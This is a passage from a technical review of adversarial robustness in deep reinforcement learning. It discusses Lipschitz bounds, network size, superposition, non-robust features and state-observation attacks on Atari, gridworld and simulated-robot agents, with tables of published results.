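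| Dimension | √(nd/p), 1 million transitions | √(nd/p), 50 million transitions | Weights needed to bring it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,224 | 129 | 913 | 28 billion or 1.4 trillion |
| 50 | 5.4 | 38 | 50 million or 2.5 billion |

The meaning of a Lipschitz constant of 129 depends on the scale of the inputs. The law's standard examples have inputs of length about 1. A stack of four all-white frames has length √28,224 = 168, so dividing every pixel by 168 gives a similar scale. Changing every pixel by 0.001 of its original range then changes the input by a length of 0.001, so the output of a network with a Lipschitz constant of 129 could change by at most 0.129.

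In the earlier Pong example, "up" was worth 1.6 more than "down". To close that gap with a change of 0.001 per pixel, the attacker would need a slope of 1,600. So even the larger estimate for a million transitions does not imply that DQN is fragile enough for that attack to work. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the constant C, and many positions have much smaller gaps.

The theorem does not strictly apply to DQN. Consecutive stacks share three of their four frames, so the examples are far from independent. The labels also change every time the agent updates its target network. The Atari console itself adds no randomness, so it is hard to say what the noise level is or whether DQN fits below it. The figures of 129 and 5 therefore show how the law scales, not measurements of the network.

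### Other data and other measures of robustness

Without isoperimetry, the case for very large networks is weaker. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved that the Lipschitz constant of a network that fits its training data has a lower limit of order √(n/p), where n is the number of training examples and p the number of weights. This holds for any distribution of inputs in a bounded space. The limit doesn't depend on the input dimension, so about n weights might be enough for a smooth fit. For DQN with a million transitions, √(n/p) is 0.77.

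Wu and colleagues also proved that the steepness of a model that fits the random errors in n examples must be at least of order n^(1/d), however many weights the model has. For a million examples, n^(1/d) is about 1.3 when d is 50 and 16 when d is 5. The limit rises with n because more examples in the same space are closer together, so the model has to change more steeply between them to fit their errors. More data can therefore make a model less smooth if it still fits the noise.

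A Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure of robustness for an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, because doubling every Q-value doubles the constant but changes no action. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead measured the average distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer. They proved that a classifier that fits its training data too closely needs on the order of nd weights to keep this distance large. The result again assumes independent examples and isoperimetry.

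von Berg and colleagues tested image classifiers from 128 to 2,048 units wide, all trained to at least 99 per cent accuracy on their training images. They altered each image by increasing amounts until the classifier changed its answer, then recorded the distance from the original image. The average distance rose with width and then levelled off. The true distances may be shorter, because an attack can miss a smaller change that would also work. A higher average can still leave some observations with small distances, and an attacker needs only those. The paper leaves open whether the necessary number of weights would also be sufficient for robustness. It cites earlier work that proved this for one simplified type of network and found that it fails for another.

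Smoothness on the training examples does not guarantee robustness on new ones either. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the difference in error between the two. Suppose a model with Lipschitz constant L fits every noisy label exactly, and the attacker may make changes up to length ρ. The average squared error under attack is then at most (Lρ)² on the training examples and at least the noise variance σ² on new ones, so the gap is at least σ² − (Lρ)². With σ² = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.01 on the training examples and at least 0.04 on new ones.

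### Larger agents that broke the rule more often

Corsi and colleagues tested the effect of network size directly on agents. They trained networks of four sizes for the grid task and for robot navigation, and kept only agents that performed well. They then averaged the adversarial rates of the four best agents at each size. The adversarial rate is the share of the input region where an agent breaks the safety rule. The rates below are percentages, and the weight counts are calculated from each network's size on the grid task.

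| Hidden layers | Weights | Adversarial rate, grid | Adversarial rate, navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 32 units | 1,476 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.69 ± 1.35 |
| 4 of 128 units | 51,204 | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 2.14 ± 1.03 |
| 4 of 256 units | 200,708 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 2.52 ± 1.58 |
| 6 of 256 units | 332,292 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 4.59 ± 0.73 |

The rate more than doubled on both tasks, and Corsi and colleagues suggest that small networks may be preferable where safety is critical. There were only four agents per size, so the spreads matter. If they are standard deviations, the difference between the smallest and largest networks is about four times its standard error on both tasks, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the first three navigation results are too close to tell apart, so the rise on that task depends almost entirely on the largest network.

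The first increase in size changed depth and width together, while the other two each changed only one. Doubling the width from 128 to 256 units clearly raised the rate only on the grid, and adding two layers clearly raised it only in navigation.

Other choices made as much difference as size. The rate for navigation agents with the standard network ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent across five random seeds, and from 1.0 to 6.5 per cent with the TD3 training algorithm. On the grid, Corsi and colleagues also varied the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, and the average rate ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 per cent. However, the function that did best on the grid did worst in navigation.

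The verifier might also contribute to the trend. ProVe can overestimate the unsafe region when it stops splitting before it has settled every piece, and its bounds tend to get looser in deeper networks. This is less of a concern on the grid, because the researchers also ran a complete analysis whenever a first estimate was below 1 per cent.

### A safe policy with twelve weights

The grid task also allows a direct check on whether the agents had too few weights. Suppose an agent scores each direction with a weighted sum of three inputs:

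score for right = (target's x − own x) − 20 × (right sensor)

The scores for left, up and down follow the same pattern, which makes twelve weights in all. On a grid eight cells wide, the difference in position is at most 7, or 7.5 with the noise. A free direction therefore scores at least −7.5, and a blocked one at most −12.5. As long as one direction is free, the agent never moves into an obstacle that it senses, however the noise changes its position.

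This policy would sometimes get stuck behind an obstacle, but its adversarial rate is zero wherever the agent has a free move. The smallest network in the experiment has 123 times as many weights as this policy, so a lack of capacity does not explain why its agents broke the rule. Training penalised only the collisions that happened, so it did little to correct the agents' behaviour in situations they rarely visited.

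The results of Corsi and colleagues do not contradict the law of robustness. The law sets a minimum Lipschitz constant for small models that fit noise. It allows large networks to be smooth but puts no upper limit on their Lipschitz constant, so training may still produce ones that are not smooth. The grid's safety rule also has no noise to fit, so the law's reason for needing many weights does not apply.

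The two results also measure different things. A network that outputs "up" for every observation is perfectly smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, but the agent still breaks the safety rule whenever there is an obstacle above it.

### Pruning and scaling

If larger agents are sometimes less safe, removing weights might help. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that when an attacker can alter an agent's observations, setting individual weights to zero cannot worsen the certified bounds on the agent's robustness. The linear attack from earlier suggests why. In that attack, the largest possible shift in a score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and deleting a weight cannot increase that sum.

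An agent can become more sensitive even as its bound improves. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 1 in the scores of two actions. Changing the pixel moves both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between the actions. If pruning deletes one of these weights, changing the pixel moves only one score and can affect the choice, even though the sum of the absolute weights has fallen. Pruning can also make the agent play worse, and the paper's analysis counts that loss separately from the gain in robustness.

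Pruning does not avoid the limit set by the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke showed that for a network with only s nonzero weights, s replaces the parameter count p in the law, up to a logarithmic factor. A pruned network can still be smooth if it stops fitting the noise, because the law then doesn't apply.

Most recent work on larger agents measures how well they play, not how well they withstand attacks. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) describes how adding weights to convolutional networks has hurt scores on single Atari games. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that large networks scaled better when a random share of their weights was removed before training. The sparse networks suffered less from interference between updates and kept more of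 their ability to learn. By contrast, *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports gains from both depth and width. In three simulated tasks, doubling the depth from four to eight layers helped more than any increase in width. The effect of size on training therefore depends on the agent's design, and the same may be true of its effect on robustness.

Evidence from outside reinforcement learning is more favourable to larger models, but much of it concerns disturbances other than crafted inputs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in the weights of vision models lowered the rate of successful attacks by about 13 percentage points, but that average mostly covers random noise, masks and naturally altered images. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, proved that the shift in tasks a simplified language-model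 architecture can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites vision studies in which depth, width and extra data all helped against attacks, but also cites work that concluded scale alone is not a full solution.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

Some failures come from a lack of data, and adding weights cannot fix them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple classification problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. The average input is a fixed list θ (theta) for class +1 and −θ for class −1. Each number in an input varies around its average with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

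A single example can be enough to classify new inputs well. The classifier multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as its weights. Each weight is very noisy, but over thousands of weights the noise mostly cancels and the signal adds up. An attack aligned with the signs of the weights prevents this cancellation, so the noise adds to the attack's effect.

For example, let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, with every entry of θ either +1 or −1. The classifier averages its training examples to get its weights, and it is right when its score for the correct class is positive. The attacker may change each number in the input by 0.5, which is half the distance between that number's mean and zero.

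| Training examples | Average score, no attack | Reduction by attack | Average score under attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | −10,300 | over 99% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | −800 | about 70% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 5,800 | 4,200 | almost none |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | almost none |

When trained on one example, the classifier makes fewer than one error in 10,000 without an attack, but it fails almost every time when attacked. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight by a factor of √n, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

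Schmidt and colleagues proved that when σ is of order d^(1/4), as here, a robust classifier needs on the order of ε²√d training examples, up to a logarithmic factor. For a fixed ε, doubling the width and height of the images would about double that number. The lower limit holds for every learning method and model, including arbitrarily large networks. In this problem, one fixed change per class is enough to defeat any method that has too few examples, which is another possible reason attacks transfer between networks.

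The result depends on the kind of data. If every number in the input is +1 or −1, rounding each altered number to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1. A classifier that does this needs only one example again. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training, even though it lowered the network's capacity. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, the step made no significant difference.

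Results on CIFAR-10 also show that a network can have enough weights to withstand attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on altered images until it classified almost all its training images correctly under attack. On new images, it was right 87 per cent of the time without an attack, but only 47 per cent with one.

Extra data has since helped, but its benefits have limits. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached a certified accuracy of 78.1 per cent with a million additional generated images. This figure is not directly comparable with the 47 per cent, which was measured using an attack. The paper also reports that the gains from more data eventually fade unless the model also grows. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that when models are trained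 on altered inputs, more data can lower their accuracy on ordinary ones.

Much of the extra data does not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into how often the answer is wrong without an attack and how often a small change to the input alters it. Only the first part requires knowing the correct answer. This could suit an agent, which collects many observations but is never given the correct actions.

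### More play is not always more information

Schmidt and colleagues assumed that examples are independent, but an agent's data come from its own play. An agent that plays well keeps returning to similar situations, so another million transitions may add little new information. In ordinary testing, the grid agents did not reach the places where they would have failed, so training on more such moves would have done little to correct those failures.

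The problem is worse if the environment may change. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) studies agents that must prepare for the worst of many possible environments while practising in only one. The events that matter most in the worst case may be rare in the practice environment, or never happen there. If they never happen, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that every event possible in the worst environment is also possible in the practice environment.

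They also point out that the values an agent needs for the worst case may be harder to compress than its ordinary values. A network large enough to play well in the practice environment could then be too small to represent a robust policy. In that case the agent would need more weights, but it would still have to encounter the rare events to learn how to handle them.

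## What inside the network does a crafted input exploit?

A crafted input may exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that are useful in training but easy to reverse. It may also exploit superposition, the overlap between features that a network stores in limited space. Both explanations can be true, because a network can learn non-robust features and also store its features with overlap. Tests on Atari agents give some support to the first explanation. The evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable comes from toy models and an image classifier, not from agents.

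### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

A feature is a property of the input that a network has learned to detect, such as a ball near the top of the screen. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image classifiers rely on many features that predict the right answer in training but stop predicting it after a small change to the input.

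Suppose a bright patch has a value of +1 or −1 and points to the right answer 80 per cent of the time. A faint texture has a value of +0.01 or −0.01 and points to the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Training rewards accuracy, so the network learns to rely on the texture. An attacker who may change each value by 0.02 can hardly affect the patch but can reverse the texture in every image, which cuts accuracy from 95 to 5 per cent.

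Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training a classifier on images with deliberately wrong labels:

1. Take an ordinary image, such as a dog, and pick another class, such as cat.
2. Change the image slightly so that a trained classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new classifier only on images made this way, and test it on ordinary images.

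The new classifier correctly labeled many of the ordinary images. Most of the training pictures labeled "cat" looked like other things, so it must have learned to recognize cats from the faint changes. If those changes had exploited a meaningless quirk of the original classifier, training on them would not have helped the new one recognize real cats.

### The same change in different games

The relabelling experiment does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because an agent's training data have no correct labels to swap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) tested a related idea on agents for six Atari games. If the fragile patterns come from the games, one small change to the input should harm an agent's performance in many situations, and perhaps the performance of agents trained on other games.

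Korkmaz trained the agents with double Q-learning, picked a random observation from a random episode, and looked for the smallest change that would alter the agent's action. Korkmaz then scaled this change to a fixed length and added it to every observation in a different episode. In some runs, that episode came from a different game, played by an agent trained on that game.

Of the two methods for finding the change, the Carlini–Wagner method keeps the sum of the squared changes small, and the elastic-net method also limits the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels. The table shows the average damage over ten episodes, on a scale where 0 means no loss of score and 1 means as bad as taking the worst action at every step.

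| Game | Random noise | Elastic net, same game | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Elastic net, another game | Carlini–Wagner, another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.078 | 0.764 | 0.118 | 0.496 | 0.022 |
| Road Runner | 0.027 | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.919 |
| James Bond | 0.038 | 0.612 | 0.019 | 0.910 | 0.304 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.054 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.036 |
| Time Pilot | 0.031 | 0.517 | 0.228 | 0.312 | 0.017 |
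| Pong | 0.045 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.966 |

The elastic-net changes did far more harm than noise in every game, even when they came from another game. But the Carlini–Wagner changes from another game did no more harm than noise in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot. Sensitivity to the same change is therefore common across these games, but how common depends on the method used to find the change.

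In the game James Bond, reusing a single elastic-net change for every observation did much more damage (0.612) than computing a new one each time (0.098). The fixed change kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The recalculated changes pushed it towards varying actions, which did less harm.

The altered choices also favoured particular actions in other games. In Crazy Climber, 71 per cent of them went to one action. In Road Runner, 28 per cent went to the two actions that move the player directly left, whereas an even spread over the alternatives would have put about 12 per cent there. Korkmaz sees this as evidence that the change to the input imitates a feature the agent uses when it chooses the favoured action.

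The pull towards one action also has a simpler explanation. Suppose an agent scores each action with a weighted sum of the pixels. Adding a small multiple of one action's weights to the observation raises that action's score by the same amount in every state, whether or not the weights pick out a pattern that helps the agent play. Korkmaz measured how sensitive the agents were to each change but did not test whether the change carried useful information, which is the step that made the relabelling result convincing.

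The effect across games is harder to explain this way, because each agent had its own weights. But their similar network designs could make them sensitive to similar changes. Korkmaz tested four versions of the agent in Pong, and all of them lost almost all of their performance (0.97 to 1.00). These versions differ in how they draw from the replay memory and in how their last layers compute Q-values, but all four process the pixels with the same convolutional design. The test therefore cannot separate the influence of that design from the influence of the games.

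Korkmaz also attacked agents trained to resist altered observations, using changes computed from ordinary agents.

| Game | Random noise | Change from an ordinary agent, same game | Change from an ordinary agent, another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| Bank Heist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

Robust training had not removed the shared sensitivity. However, Korkmaz's only criterion for the size of the changes was that random noise of the same size would do little harm, so the changes may have been larger than those these agents had been trained to withstand.

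### How slight overlaps add up

Superposition is a possible explanation of how a network stores its features. A layer outputs a list of numbers, each of which is one dimension. In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction, a fixed list of numbers that the layer adds to its output in proportion to how strongly the feature is present. Later layers read a feature by taking the inner product of the output with that feature's direction. If all the directions are at right angles, the features do not interfere with each other, but a layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 such directions. If there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

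Take three features in two dimensions, with directions T = (1, 0), A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (0.6, −0.8). If A and B are each present at strength 0.5 and T is absent, the layer's output is

0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.6, 0)

T is the only absent feature, yet the inner product with T is the largest, at 0.6, compared with 0.36 for A and for B.

Each overlap can be much smaller if there are more of them. When 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, each direction's squared overlaps with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. Its overlap with itself is 1, which leaves 4 for the other 99, so a typical overlap is √(4/99), or about 0.2.

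In ordinary use, one feature at full strength therefore adds about 0.2 to the reading of another, and the network can remove this interference by subtracting a small constant. An attacker can instead change all 99 other features by 0.1 each, up or down depending on the sign of each feature's overlap with the target feature. Each change shifts the target's reading by only about 0.02, but together they shift it by 2. With random signs, the typical total shift would be 0.2. A change of the same overall size (the square root of the summed squares) made to the target feature alone would raise its reading by only 1.

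Many small changes add up inside the network, as they do across pixels. The attacker can repeat this from layer to layer, because the false outputs of one layer become inputs to the next.

### Changing the overlap in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed this link between superposition and crafted inputs in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and showed in very small networks that an attacker could exploit the overlaps. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these tests. Their toy network squeezes a list of 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original list:

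x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, W is the 20 × 100 weight matrix, and b holds a constant for each feature. The entries of WᵀW are the inner products between the features' directions, so the researchers could measure the overlap exactly, which nobody can do in an ordinary network.

Gorton and Lewis controlled the overlap through sparsity, the share of features that are zero in a typical input. If every feature is always active, overlaps cause constant errors, so the network stores few features and ignores the rest, but it can store more with little harm if features are rarely active together. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, ranging from every feature active in every input to a tenth active, and attacked each with one gradient step of up to 10 per cent of the average input's length, chosen to worsen the reconstruction.

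Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the type of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between the two was about 0.99. With the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, so it depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

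Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which could affect vulnerability on its own. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their conclusion, because fewer active features leave an attacker fewer paths through the network. They also tested the reverse direction by training new networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at the same sparsity. In one pair they compared closely, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one.

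The robust networks often withstood attacks better than expected from their remaining superposition. Robust training must therefore change something besides the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some patterns of overlap between features are easier to attack than others.

### Indirect evidence from an image classifier

Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and not the reverse, because there is no known way to change superposition directly in a network of that kind. They compared an ordinary version with three that other researchers had trained to withstand increasingly large attacks.

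One study measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features. Rebuilding the output should be harder when the layer has more features in superposition. With 8, 16 or 32 features allowed at a time, the autoencoders rebuilt the layer outputs of the more robust classifiers more accurately.

This fits the idea that robust training reduces superposition, and Gorton and Lewis know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust training makes a layer's outputs vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if no features had overlapped to begin with.

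Gorton and Lewis also used the autoencoders to count how many features an image activates. They compared 100,000 ordinary images with attacked versions, using a one-step attack and a stronger attack with many steps.

| Part of ResNet18 | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
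| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The many-step attack nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, as one would expect if it worked by activating many overlapping features at once, but the one-step attack added only about two there. The increase in active features under attack doesn't show that their overlaps cause the wrong answer.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of networks' vulnerability to crafted inputs. It cannot be the only cause, because Goodfellow and colleagues successfully attacked a weighted sum, which has no hidden layer where features could overlap.

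### Which features robust training discards

Superposition suggests another explanation for the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis propose that an attack towards "cat" activates a mixture of features that are useful in themselves, so a new network can learn something about cats from the attacked images. The attack would then exploit both the useful features and the way the network stores them.

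Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that robust training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space and so reduces their overlap. Elimadi tested this on the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, at four levels of sparsity from 0.78 to 0.90. At each level, the robustly trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one. The result is limited in range because Elimadi chose those levels from the region where the difference consistently appeared.

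Elimadi divided the features in advance into 30 "robust" ones, multiplied by 6, and 70 "non-robust" ones, multiplied by 0.2, to find out which the network dropped. Robust training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the design made it very likely. The attacker could change an input by up to 10 per cent of the average input's length, or about 1. No weak feature could exceed 0.2, so the attack could overwhelm any of them. The toy network also reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, so its weak features are not misleading clues in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up is only an approximation and that the idea still needs testing in real networks.

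### Cleaner neurons than expected

Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do, adopted the idea of superposition largely because single neurons (hidden units) seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026 several studies found much less of this mixing than expected, which weakens one of the main reasons for the idea.

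In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included.

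Cammarata's results for image models challenge superposition more directly. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds, but did not start to combine unrelated ones. A network that saves space by grouping similar things does not have to pack as many unrelated features into overlapping directions.

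*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines both what activates a language model's neurons and what they contribute to its output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

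These findings do not rule out overlap between directions. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total called the residual stream. Two neurons can each have one clear function and still add lists that overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) similarly point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly separate features would have to pass through a channel with too few dimensions to keep them apart. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accordingly expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

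The harm that overlaps can do is also hard to detect on ordinary inputs. In the 100-feature example, a small constant hides the interference until an attacker lines up many weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92 per cent of activations in the specialised parts of a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model evidently depends little on weak activations on ordinary text, but they could still matter when an attacker coordinates them.

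The number of neurons involved can be large even when their share is small. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in error to 2.9 per cent fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 language model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

Features may not behave like fixed directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two directions that each steered the model towards a different task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third task. Simple sums of overlaps would not predict these effects, so the vector example can only approximate real networks.

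In DQN, the last convolution passes 3,136 numbers to a layer of 512 units, and each number is multiplied by its own fixed list of 512 weights. At most 512 of those lists can be at right angles to one another, so many must overlap even if every convolutional unit detects only one feature. Some of that overlap may be useful, for example between units that detect the ball in neighbouring places. An attacker also cannot set the 3,136 numbers freely, because they can be changed only through the pixels. Korkmaz's experiments show that agents are sensitive to certain changes, but they did not measure whether overlaps like these cause the damage.

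## Would an exact table of states and actions be safe?

An exact table would not be safe from an attacker who can misreport the state. A table has no shared weights or overlapping features to exploit, and it has rows only for real states, so an attacker cannot feed it an image the game could never produce. But the agent still looks up the row that matches its observation, so if the attacker reports a different state, the agent takes an action that suits the reported state and may be badly wrong for the true one.

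### An optimal policy that walks into traps

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on a small grid in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It earns 1 point for reaching the target, which ends the game, and loses 1 point for hitting a trap, which doesn't. The researchers computed the best policy exactly, without a neural network, and the agent walked to the target.

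They then let an attacker report a neighbouring cell instead of the agent's own. Under the worst such attacker, the same agent never reaches the target and hits a trap again and again, so its total reward falls without limit. (With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total cannot fall below −10, the result of hitting a trap on every step.)

Suppose cells A and B are neighbours, with a trap directly above A. The way to the target from B is up, so the table correctly lists "up" for B. If the attacker reports B when the agent is on A, the agent steps up into the trap. Further false reports can then lead it back to A.

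*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests 500 separately trained tables on a 5 × 5 grid. An agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching a gold cell and loses 10 for hitting a bomb. Gold and bomb both end the game, which otherwise stops after 1,000 steps. The agents averaged 7.35 points without an attacker and −612 with attackers trained against this kind of agent. An agent can hit the bomb only once, so most of the loss must come from walking in circles. A step in the wrong direction loses only about two points, counting the step back, but the attacker can cause hundreds of them.

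### Weak networks and weak policies

Zhang and colleagues distinguish weakness in the function approximator from weakness in the policy. When an attacker changes each pixel of a Pong frame by 0.001, the ball is still plainly visible and a better network could find it, so the weakness is in the approximator. In the gridworld, the agent reads its observation perfectly, but the observation is false. A better network would not help, because the weakness is in the policy, which treats every observation as true.

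The researchers think the approximator is the main problem in Atari games. Simulated robots are different because their observations are short lists of quantities such as joint positions and speeds, and changing one of these numbers misreports the robot's posture. On the one-legged Hopper, making the network less and less sensitive to small changes never protected it as well as training against a learned attacker. At the strongest setting for reducing sensitivity, the robot's return without an attack fell to 1,436, less than half that of an ordinary agent.

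Some attacks both give the agent a false observation and exploit its network's sensitivity to small changes. Russo and Proutiere trained an attacker that could shift the ball or a paddle by one pixel in the picture a Pong agent received. After 500 episodes of training, the attacker cut the agent's score from the highest possible to nearly the lowest. The shifted ball is a false observation, but one pixel should rarely change the best move, so the network's sensitivity probably causes most of the damage.

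### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation a formal definition. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s), which lists the states that the attacker may report when the true state is s. Each step then runs as follows:

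1. The attacker sees the true state s and reports some ŝ from B(s).
2. The agent, which sees only ŝ, chooses an action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
3. The environment pays the reward for taking a in s and moves on from s.

In the gridworld, B(s) contains the neighbouring cells. For an image, it contains every picture within the perturbation budget.

### Why finding the worst attacker is a reinforcement learning problem

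Suppose the agent has finished training, so its policy no longer changes. From the attacker's side, the agent is then just another part of the environment. If the attacker reports ŝ in state s, the probability of arriving in s′ is

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the agent's actions and p is the environment's own rule. This probability depends only on the current state and the attacker's report. If the attacker also receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its "action" is the state it reports.

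In such a process there is always a best policy, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. The same therefore holds for the worst attacker of a fixed, memoryless agent. On a small grid, one can compute it by repeating the update

V(s) ← min Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where the minimum runs over all ŝ in B(s), and the two sums run over actions and next states. The values converge to the agent's expected return under the worst attack.

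An attacker who doesn't know π or p can learn by trial and error, like any other agent. It must see the true states and rewards and play many episodes against the victim, but it doesn't need the victim's weights. Russo and Proutiere made the same argument in 2019.

Planning ahead can help an attacker even when the agent uses an exact table. Russo and Proutiere had an agent try to reach either of two opposite corners of a 6 × 6 grid. The best attack kept it wandering forever from 27 of the 34 starting cells. A simpler attack, modelled on that of Huang and colleagues, worked from only 10. Another, which tried to make the agent take its least preferred action, worked from 26, so a good rule of thumb can come close to the best attack on a simple task.

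### Learned attackers on simulated robots

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train both four simulated robots and the attackers against them. They compared these attackers with random noise and several earlier attacks. One earlier attack uses gradients to change the robot's current action as much as possible. Another learns to estimate the robot's future reward, then follows the gradient of that estimate. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

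| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Gradient of estimated reward | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The best gradient-based attack more or less stopped Ant and HalfCheetah, while the learned attacker, which can plan over a whole episode, made them run backwards.

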